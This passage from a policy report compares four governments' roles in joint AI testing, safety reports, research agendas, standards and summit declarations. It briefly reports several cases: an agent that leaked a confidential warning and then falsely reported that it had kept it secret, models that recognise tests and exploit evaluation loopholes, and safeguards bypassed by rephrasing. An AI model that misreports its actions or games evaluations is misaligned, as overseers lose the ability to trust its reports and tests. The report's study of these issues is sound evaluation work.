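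Canada's work on Farsi shows that the combined score can be misleading. With innocent users, both agents did better in Farsi than in English, even when a file contained a hidden malicious instruction. The Canadian researchers found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and thought the agents were often too incompetent to carry out the attack, so they did not conclude that the Farsi safeguards were stronger. They expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it, so governments would be wrong to take comfort from the present score.

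Automated grading was also less reliable for agents. The better of two judge models disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Grading an agent means following every step it took, and the judges often missed the point where it began doing something harmful. In one case a judge identified that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal.

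The British part of the exercise was closer to a laboratory experiment. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on two sets of hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. They learned the following about the settings:

- **Choice of test:** This had the largest effect. One model solved about two-thirds of the challenges in the easier set, Intercode, and about a tenth of those in the harder one, Cybench.
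- **Temperature:** This setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 for one model, the agent tried many more different actions on Intercode but its score fell by 39 per cent. The other model hardly changed. (The report's list of key findings names the wrong model here.)
- **Token limit:** Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, brought almost no extra successes. Most of the benefit came before 1 million.
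- **Attempts:** Going from one attempt to five made the results more certain, but going from five to ten added little.
- **Prompts and tools:** Changing the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on success, partly because agents found ways round the missing tool. They used far more tokens in doing so.

Some of this advice quickly became outdated. Nine months later, AISI set a token limit for Claude Mythos Preview that was 40 times the standard limit in the joint exercise. Newer models can use the extra tokens. Seah and colleagues had warned that a stronger model might need a higher limit. Their general recommendation, to try several limits on a few tasks first and then set the limit above the point where the score stops rising, still works.

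The testers also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or unavailable services, in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The agents could have found other ways to solve those tasks, so the faults do not explain all the failures. But a government that saw only the scores might have concluded that the models were worse at hacking than they were.

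### One model, two laboratories

In the multilingual exercise and in Singapore's part of the agent exercise, Singapore ran nearly all the models itself. This made the languages easier to compare, since all the answers came from the same equipment, but the exercises could not show whether another institute would have got the same result with its own software. Singapore and South Korea tested that in a bilateral study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), published in June.

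The two institutes each designed six office tasks. These tested whether agents could handle confidential information during ordinary work, with no attacks or hidden instructions meant to trick them. In one of Singapore's tasks, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everybody a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mentioned that the agent's employer might sue that company, so a careful agent would leave this out of the email to the other company.

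Both institutes tested the same three models on the same tasks, with ten runs of each. They used the same grading criteria and the same judge model. But each built its own testing software, and the scores for one model, Model B, on Singapore's six tasks came out quite differently:

| | Singapore's set-up | South Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with every step correct | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
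| Runs with no unsafe handling of data | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Runs both fully correct and fully safe | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) |
| Individual correctness criteria met | 292 of 320 (91.3%) | 274 of 320 (85.6%) |

The combined score fell by more than 23 percentage points, but Model B was almost equally safe in both laboratories. The whole difference came from correctness, where it met only 18 fewer criteria out of 320. The strict scoring rule magnified this gap, because a run with about five criteria fails if the agent misses one.

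Model B led the next best model on these tasks by 35 points in Singapore and by about 8 points in South Korea. The models ranked in the same order in both countries, but a company comparing products could easily have been misled, because only the Singaporean result would have justified paying much more for Model B.

Baek and colleagues did not establish which part of the set-up caused the difference. An agent in the Korean version had to use a tool to ask the simulated user a question, whereas Singapore's software passed messages between them automatically. The two versions also differed in their limits on run length and in some of the simulated office systems. Luck may also have contributed, since this was by far the largest of six such gaps. The other five were all under 5 points, which is fairly encouraging for two teams working separately.

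Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and found some failures that someone skimming an agent's final message would miss. One agent knew it must not tell a customer about an internal warning on their account. It told the customer anyway, then reported that it had kept the warning secret.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

The four governments have played very different parts in the Network's exercises, as the reports and Adan and colleagues' comparison show.

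| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Co-led | Took part | Led and ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | No recorded role | Translated and analysed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu | Analysed Farsi, helped analyse cybersecurity results |
| Singapore | Co-led | Led, ran models in all ten languages | Led and ran tests on fraud and data leaks |
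| Australia | No recorded role | Analysed Mandarin, ran its own test | Ran cybersecurity tests, checked grading in English |

Singapore's institute wrote the grading guides, supplied the software and led most of the analysis, despite having about a tenth of AISI's budget. Australia ran models in both of the later exercises before it had announced an institute. Canada had an institute by then, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises.

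It is unclear whether Canada chose only to grade answers. Access to the models was not an obstacle in the multilingual exercise, since both were open-weight. Dividing the work this way may have been sensible, because Canadian researchers supplied some of the best analysis and running the same prompts again would have added less. But an institute that only grades answers does not learn to build a test or notice when the software is broken.

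Adan and colleagues worry most about Kenya, which also has no recorded model runs. Kenya wrote the new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them, and the scoring followed a framework set by the lead institutes. Adan and colleagues argue that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would make exercises slower and probably messier, but it would also create more institutes that can check one another's results, which is the main reason to have a network.

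### The guidance of 2026

On 12 February 2026 the Network published a list of points its members agreed on about automated evaluation. The AI Security Institute said the list came from technical workshops in San Diego and the members' continuing work. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the members agreed on principles for clear objectives, transparency and reproducibility. They left open how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, and what testers should disclose. NIST, the American standards agency, also announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

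In April Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, promised that best practice on evaluating AI models would be ready in July, according to Reuters. The Network delivered it on time. Its members met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's first full guidance document.

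*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES, is a practical manual for outside testers who use existing tests. It recommends deciding what to measure before choosing a test, checking that the test is hard enough to separate the best models, and looking for signs that a model saw the questions during training. If a judge model does the grading, testers should compare its grades with human ones on a representative sample.

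The most useful advice from NAAIMES is to always grade two models' answers by the same criteria when comparing them, but not always to use the same prompt. Testers have to keep the prompt fixed if they want to know how both models respond to it, but if they want to know what each model can do at its best, they may need to find the wording and settings that suit each one. They should record every change so that others can judge whether the comparison was fair.

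The document does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, how a model tends to behave, whether a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do, or how to interpret results. These are the subjects that matter most for a frontier model with hacking or biological skills. The document covers automated tests of capability because new testers will probably start with them, which is reasonable for a first document. But by July 2026 AISI was well beyond this kind of test, and the Network had already learned a good deal about agents a year earlier. Its members plan to cover agents next.

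Four members wrote shorter papers to go with the guidance. Singapore's is about testing whole systems in realistic conditions, and France's is about what to do first when money and time are short. The EU's AI Office wrote about the risks a test should address. Canada's paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from its industry ministry, ISED.

The Canadian paper illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that model might score anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent on similar questions. If another model gets 87, there may be no good reason to call it better. Many published rankings of AI models depend on gaps of this size.

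ISED also proposes different levels of disclosure for different readers. The public would get the method and the limitations, but not the questions about weapons or the working jailbreaks. Developers would get the details they need to fix their models. Trusted bodies, including the Network's members, would fall between the two and could receive jailbreak methods securely. If adopted, the arrangement would help Singapore because it has no Five Eyes channel.

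Australia's main contribution to the Network's methods remains its test runs and its analysis of Mandarin. It wrote none of the four papers.

### Do joint tests affect real releases?

So far the Network's exercises have had little direct effect on whether or how companies release models. The models identified in the reports were already public. The results are anonymous, so a hospital or bank cannot use them to choose a product, and a regulator cannot use them to question a developer. The results are also slow to appear. The institutes published an evaluation report on the multilingual exercise in June 2025, four months after it took place, whereas AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

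The institutes kept the models anonymous because they wanted to compare methods, and naming the weaker one would have turned a technical exercise into a dispute with its developer. Some governments might then have refused to take part. But anonymity also meant that nobody outside the institutes could act on the safety findings, even when they were worrying.

Tests by two institutes have come closer to informing real decisions. The British and American institutes named the models they tested jointly, o1 and Kimi K3, and tested o1 before its release. Two partners can agree on secrecy and a timetable much more easily than ten can. The Singapore–Korea study could instead help a company decide how much access to give an office agent, a decision that many more organisations face than whether to release a frontier model.

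The exercises probably influence releases indirectly, through the methods institutes use in their own work. A tester who knows that a judge model can miss half the harmful answers in Japanese will check more Japanese answers by hand before telling a developer that its safeguards hold. This influence is hard to prove because institutes rarely explain where a particular precaution came from.

A more ambitious exercise would test a named open-weight model in the week it comes out. The institutes could agree on the tests and grading beforehand, each run them on its own equipment, and publish the scores together within a fortnight. No developer would have to grant early access, and governments would get results while people were still deciding whether to use the model. But Adan and colleagues found no published Network exercise after July 2025, so the members would first have to start testing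 together again.

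## Producing shared evidence and technical standards

Joint tests show governments how a few models handle a few tasks. Ministers writing policy also need to know what researchers as a whole have found, and companies selling AI abroad need tests that their foreign customers will accept. The UK has focused mostly on the first need, through an international scientific report. Singapore has worked on both, with a research agenda and free testing software.

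### The International AI Safety Report

After Bletchley, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the scientific report that the governments had agreed on, and AISI supplied the secretariat. The UK government modelled the report's rules partly on those of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, but left out the line-by-line government approval of summaries that makes the IPCC slow. The chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

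Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on the drafts. The UN, the EU and the OECD also have seats. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes professors from Brazil and India and a Sony executive for Japan. The UK, Canada and Singapore chose officials: Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at DSIT; Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser; and Denise Wong of IMDA. Australia had no nominee at that point and later chose Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO's Data61.

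Officials from several governments commented on drafts of the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, but the writers were free to ignore their comments. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) slightly overstates this independence when it describes the edition as free of any government influence over its content.

If the panel cannot agree, Bengio decides. Members who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), records such an objection from Ireland's nominee, who thought its tone was too negative. The same edition explains that experts disagree about the worst risks, often because they have different expectations of what society will do to limit those risks, how well that will work and how fast AI will improve. Two researchers can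 therefore accept every test result on today's models and still disagree about the risks in 2030.

Because no country has a veto, the International AI Safety Report can be blunter than the Bletchley Declaration, which diplomats drafted. The drawback is that a government can take part and then decline to endorse the result. The United States had a nominee on the panel in July 2025 and commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but did not back the final version. This does not weaken the evidence, but it may reduce the report's influence in Washington, where it would matter most.

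### What the 2026 edition found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It describes the evidence on cybersecurity as robust. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their attacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, but it is still unclear how much practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, hold attackers back.

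Early evidence showed no effect on total employment, but some decline in demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control, though they were improving at some of the skills they would need to do so.

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is the most awkward finding for testing institutes, because a model could pass a test and keep an undetected dangerous ability. Safeguards had improved, but users could still get round some of them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks, and most of this work remained voluntary.

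The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Governments that disagree about regulation can all accept this description, but the report does not recommend policies, so it leaves open how they should respond.

The evidence in the 2026 edition stops in December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months after publication, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes finished a simulated attack that would take experts about 20 hours. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but by April a minister relying on the February text would have underestimated what the best models could do.

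Bengio's team had already tried to shorten the delay with two Key Updates, because the field was moving too fast for one report a year (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities in October 2025, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management a month later. The number of companies with risk frameworks had more than doubled that year, but it was uncertain whether the frameworks worked (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). Even monthly updates would not replace AISI's own tests. The yearly report is better suited to questions that change slowly, such as why safeguards fail or how AI affects employment.

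The 2026 edition is also narrower than the previous one. Bengio's team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on frontier risks, a year after the British government removed bias from AISI's remit. The team referred readers with broader concerns to other sources, including a new UN scientific panel. The UN (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July and expects the first full report in 2027. Canada, Singapore and Australia all define AI safety broadly, so they may come to need the UN's report more than the UK does.

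### How the four governments have used it

Canada has made the most concrete use of the Report, since CIFAR used it as the first guide in deciding which research to fund. In Singapore, IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) cites the 2026 edition when describing the changes that led the government to reconvene researchers and revise its research agenda.

In the British and Australian examples, the governments mostly pass the Report on. Kyle (2025) sent the first full edition to the chair of the House of Commons science committee in January 2025, in a letter that began with the government's plans for growth through AI. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page last updated in June 2026, summarises the findings for Australian readers. It adds that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt appropriate risk management, a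 mild recommendation of the kind Bengio's team avoids.

The UK promised to run the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home, and said that discussions at the UN and in the Network would inform the choice. By 2026 the secretariat had nine people from AISI and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. Moving the Report to the UN would give more countries a stake in it, but governments there would probably ask to approve the text. Sharing the staffing between AISI and Mila looks like the better arrangement for now, and it already offers some protection against a British budget cut.

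### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio's team summarises what researchers know, while the Singapore Consensus lists what they should study next. It came from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, held in Singapore on 26 April 2025, two and a half months after the Paris summit. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped coordinate the writing, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

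The organisers drafted a text from Bengio's report and from existing research agendas, and the participants commented on it over several rounds. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, sort the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack.
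- **Development:** specifying how a system should behave, building it to do so and checking the result.
- **Control:** watching a system after release and stepping in when it goes wrong.

The areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons falls under development if the system is defined to include the filter, and under control if the system is only the language model.

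Tegmark and colleagues argue that even rivals have reason to share some of this work. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but exchange safety information, because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Their first example for AI is an agreed threshold for unacceptable risk. The comparison with aviation is weaker where a safety test is also a guide to a model's most dangerous abilities, or where a method that makes models more reliable also makes them sell better. The 2026 edition of the Consensus makes an explicit exception for sensitive intellectual property.

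Singapore was a good host because it has no frontier developer to protect and belongs to neither the G7 nor the Five Eyes, so a Chinese scientist could attend without seeming to join a Western bloc. American companies also already used it as a base in Asia. The organisers left policy out and invited people in a personal capacity, so researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences could work on the text with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without committing a government or an employer to anything. Staff from AISI, Mila and CSIRO also took part.

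The group met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with people from 13 countries. The contributors now included Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, whereas most Chinese participants in 2025 came from universities and research institutes. Two contributors came from a research academy under China's industry ministry. Neither year's list includes anyone from the US federal government, so Singapore has brought Chinese and US researchers together but not their governments.

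*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth research area because incidents were rising despite efforts to prevent them. This area covers work such as patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The paper also puts more weight on open-weight models, which it places 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the skill.

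A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents. Under "least privilege", an agent gets only the access its task requires, so an agent that books meetings cannot open the payroll. Others require that people can trace actions to an identifiable agent and can interrupt it. Some principles are fairly easy to apply with existing tools, but researchers are still working on methods for managing groups of agents.

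The Consensus has no budget, and scientists find it much easier to agree that a problem deserves study than on what to do about it. It would be more useful if funders in several countries divided its list of research problems among themselves. Casper and Mindermann themselves say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For image-based sexual abuse, they consider the science fairly mature and blame slow standardisation and adoption.

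### How a test becomes a standard

A technical standard is a written method or set of requirements that people working independently can apply in the same way. Singapore and South Korea, for example, tested whether AI agents doing office work leak confidential information. To turn that test into a standard, the testers would first have to define a leak and show that their tasks detect one. They would then have to run the test twice in the same laboratory, check that the scores roughly match, and have other laboratories repeat it.

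The Korean and Singaporean results show how hard that last step is. With a pass mark of 50 per cent on the combined score, Model B would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea. Tegmark and colleagues list this kind of work under metrology, the science of measurement, and note that better measurements would reduce the need for large safety margins.

Once a method is stable, a country's standards body can propose it as an international standard. For AI, the main forum is a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two largest international standards organisations. The UK, Canada, Singapore and Australia each take part through a national body. Experts draft the text, the national bodies comment and vote, and the process often takes about three years. Auditors can then certify companies against the published standard, and customers or regulators can ask for the certificate.

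Three years is too long for a test of frontier models, which can become too easy as quickly as AISI's Zero Energy range did. Published questions may also end up in a model's training data, which makes later scores unreliable. A standard can avoid both problems by specifying the procedure and letting testers renew the tasks. It would cover, for example, the number of attempts, the checks on automated grading and what testers must disclose. The Network's July 2026 guidance is an early version of this approach for automated tests.

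ISO and IEC took a different approach with ISO/IEC 42001, their best-known AI standard, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but the certificate is not evidence that any particular model is safe.

Governments can also start developing a technical standard by writing a code of practice. In January 2025 the UK published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification within a few months. ETSI could move quickly partly because the code consists of security practices, such as protecting training data and tracking software components, which don't require anyone to reproduce a test score.

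### AI Verify and Singapore's toolkits

AI Verify, which IMDA launched in 2022 and made open source in 2023, is somewhere between a test and a standard. A company answers questions about its procedures and runs software that checks a model's fairness, its robustness and how well people can explain its decisions. The company then gets a report to show its customers, but there is no pass mark. The first version was for older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applications. IMDA later added Moonshot, which tests language models and was used in the Network's multilingual exercise.

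In 2025 Singapore tried the approach on products already in use, pairing 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms test the whole application with its own data and users. The scheme also brings private testers some business and gives IMDA some experience of which methods work before anyone writes them into a standard.

AI Verify's weakness is that a company can test its own product, choose what to publish and still advertise that it used a government toolkit. Buyers would learn more from an independent tester's report. But free software is a real improvement for a small firm that would otherwise do no testing.

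Singapore's comparison of AI Verify with the American risk framework shows how countries can connect different systems without merging them. Officials match each requirement in one document to its nearest equivalent in the other, so a company that has met the requirements of one can see how much it still has to do to meet the other's.

### Security standards from London and Ottawa

The UK and Canada could use the same technique for the "interoperable" AI security standards that the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026. Matching the documents is easier than trusting each other's auditors, but both are necessary, because a strict standard means little if a careless auditor signs the certificate. Most of the important models come from American companies, so the plan will have much more effect if those companies adopt the standards too.

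AISI has a more urgent task. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, the institute will publish "details on new international standards for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AISI can only propose these standards, because a national institute cannot issue an international standard by itself. Burnham has asked the AI companies to work with AISI on the standards, which he wants to use as a basis for the Manchester Compact. Although the companies know best which requirements are practical, they also have the most to gain from vague ones.

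AISI has enough experience to specify how many days testers need with a model, which findings a developer must report and to whom, and that testers need a version without safeguards. These specifications should be clear enough for the Canadian or Australian institute to apply without asking AISI to explain them.

### Help for countries without an institute

Most countries take no part in this work. A speaker at the UN cited an estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The speaker argued that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure and in which languages. Kenya's limited role in the Network's exercises partly supports this.

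Singapore helps mainly by writing guidance with its neighbours and other small countries. It led work on a guide to AI governance that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, adopted in 2024, and the members later extended it to generative AI. Singapore also published an AI playbook with Rwanda in September 2024 through the Forum of Small States, a UN group it founded in 1992. Such documents cost very little, and a ministry with three officials working on technology can use them straight away, but those officials won't learn from them how to test a model.

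In a 2026 testing challenge run by Singapore, people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data, in English and in regional languages, according to the Singapore institute's page on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. The participants gained some practice, and Singapore got results in languages its own staff may not speak.

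The UK and Canada have paid for people and laboratories. At the time of the Bletchley summit, they and other funders announced an £80 million programme called AI for Development, with a focus on Africa. Its aims included supporting at least eight research laboratories at African universities and helping ten countries with regulation. The British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre have been its main partners. Funding laboratories is slower than sending a playbook, and much of the research concerns farming, health and local languages, with little on frontier risks. But a country that wants its own testing team in 2030 will have to recruit from laboratories like these.

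Burnham's offer of 30 November 2026 is the only one of these that directly concerns frontier models. He said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries, but the announcement included no budget, conditions or number of places. AISI could easily train foreign officials and help them use its Inspect software. Sharing what it learns from unreleased models would be far harder, because of its promises to developers and the US government's recent interest in who sees new models first. Its staff are also already stretched. A sensible start would be to offer a few places a year to testers from countries outside the Network, who would each commit to running an evaluation at home afterwards.

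Australia has concentrated on cyber security in its region. Its foreign ministry pays for cyber training in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and the government can send specialists to a Pacific country after a serious attack. Australia can offer less help with testing AI while its institute is still new. Help with securing networks is probably more useful to Pacific island governments, since they do not test frontier models but may well be attacked by somebody using one.

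## Deciding which international texts to sign

Several projects the four governments now share, including the Network, began as a sentence in a summit declaration. Diplomats settle most of the wording before a summit opens, and most attending governments then sign. The UK signed in Seoul in 2024 and in New Delhi in 2026 but refused in Paris in 2025, while Canada, Singapore and Australia signed all three times.

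### What a signature commits a government to

Like the Bletchley texts, the later summit declarations are not binding, so a government can approve one quickly. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), the EU's member states approved the Paris text in writing, as a non-binding instrument, in under two days. All had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

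A signature still helps officials who want money for a testing institute, because they can point to a text that the prime minister has endorsed. Companies read declarations for hints of future regulation, and allies read them to see which governments are moving closer together. Because most governments sign, a refusal usually attracts more attention than a signature.

Signing a treaty is a stronger commitment, because the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose even before ratifying it. The table shows what the four governments did with each text and includes the United States and China for comparison.

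| | UK | Canada | Singapore | Australia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
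| Council of Europe AI convention (binding once ratified) | Signed 2024, not ratified | Signed 2025, not ratified | No | No | Signed 2024, not ratified | No |

### Seoul: the most specific promises

Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces both texts with their signatories. Its list of signatories to the leaders' declaration matches the one in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024).

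The ministers went into more detail about frontier risks than governments had at Bletchley, or have at any summit in the series since. They described models that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

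The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. Meanwhile, the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul were writing their own thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. The developers therefore ended up deciding for themselves when their models become too dangerous, a decision governments had hoped to share.

Governments did better at keeping their promises about testing. The ministers wanted their institutes to write testing guidelines together and to take account of different languages and cultures. The Network's multilingual exercise followed nine months later, and its guidance document followed in July 2026. Both tasks had staff, and neither required governments to agree on how much risk is too much.

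The summits' agenda also began to broaden at Seoul. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", and the ministers wrote six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The UK co-chaired the summit with South Korea, so it had accepted a wider agenda well before the Paris summit.

### What the Paris statement contained

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The text was the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", which the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories agreed on six priorities:

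- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without excessive market concentration
- good effects on jobs and growth
- environmental sustainability
- better coordination of international governance

Some of this came with practical projects. Founding members launched a platform to support AI in the public interest and help countries that lack data, computing power or trained people. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

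Safety got much less space in the statement. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". But the word "risk" appears only once, in reference to the integrity of information, and the statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or testing institutes.

The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the Paris AI summit declaration before the UK refused to sign it. The institute complained that the agenda lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

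### Why the UK refused

When news broke on 11 February that Britain had not signed the Paris AI summit declaration, the government had not ruled out signing it. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) quoted a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, as saying that discussions were continuing and that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives" in its national interest.

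Later that day Downing Street objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with the "harder questions" about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Its spokesman denied any link with the American refusal, saying "This isn't about the US."

Parliamentarians then asked for more detail. In a written answer in March, *Artificial Intelligence*, Feryal Clark (2025) said that the UK had worked hard on the wording with France but could not agree on every part. She added that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised to write to her with "the precise details"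 (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer*, 2025). In July Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote to another peer who had asked about Paris, repeating the two February objections almost word for word without identifying any specific sentence.

The security objection has some basis in the text. The Paris statement did not cover biological weapons or models that evade control, both of which were in a statement the UK had signed nine months earlier. Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed AISI to emphasise security, which was consistent with the objection.

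The governance objection is weaker. The Paris statement lists nine existing bodies and initiatives, from UNESCO's to the G20's, and includes a promise to avoid duplication, but it does not divide up the work. The Seoul Declaration has a similar list and is no clearer about who does what.

The American reasons appeared to be different, though the US gave no immediate explanation. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian states. The German broadcaster DW reported that Vance was alluding to cheap Chinese technology, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong free model. China had endorsed the Paris statement. The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, concluded that Britain and the US had declined to sign "apparently for contrary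 reasons", Britain because it thought the text was too weak and the US because it disliked this kind of international rule-making.

### How critics read the refusal

Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the UK risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on trustworthy AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. His institute also thought the text was too weak, which is compatible with his comment because a government can sign a weak text and say publicly what is missing.

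Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* says the refusal was widely considered a "volte face", since Labour had planned to regulate AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons suspected that the refusal had more to do with signals to markets and trade partners than with a change of policy. It noted that the government had just published a cybersecurity code for AI and still promised binding rules for the most powerful systems, but acknowledged that refusing without a clear explanation might undermine the UK's claim to lead on safe AI.

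UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, supported the UK's refusal to sign. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that he doubted the environmental aims could be balanced with the industry's need for energy, and he welcomed the chance to keep working closely with American partners. The BBC also reported that President Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium, and that the British government was not expected to retaliate immediately.

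The US position probably made the decision not to sign easier, although nothing on the public record proves that it was the cause. Signing would have separated the UK from the US in the week of the tariffs, over a text that the UK government found unhelpful anyway. If ministers hoped for lasting goodwill from the US, they got little. The US suspended its technology deal with the UK ten months later, and in September 2026 it asked companies to withhold new models from AISI.

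The UK would have done better to sign and publish a short note on the missing security questions. It could then have made the same criticism in its own words, without appearing to follow Vance. Officials would have had to defend a text they disliked, and other governments might have ignored the note. But refusing to sign did not produce a stronger text either, as the next summit showed.

### What the other three gained or risked

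Canada and Australia rely on the United States for their security about as much as the UK does, and the metal tariffs threatened them too. Both still signed, so these pressures did not prevent a close American ally from signing.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presents the statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul. The statement suited Australia, whose minister had gone to Bletchley more worried about disinformation and jobs than about AI escaping human control. Its broad subject was no problem for Canada, which has kept bias and misinformation within its definition of AI safety. Singapore got support for two things it was already working on, linguistic diversity and help for countries with little AI capacity. It also signed alongside China, France and India, which matters to a state that tries to stay on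 good terms with every large power.

The three countries' gains from signing were modest, and none got access to models, new powers or a promise of money. Signing also carried a small risk, because each signature on a text that barely mentions frontier dangers makes it easier for the next host to leave those dangers out altogether.

### New Delhi and the change of subject

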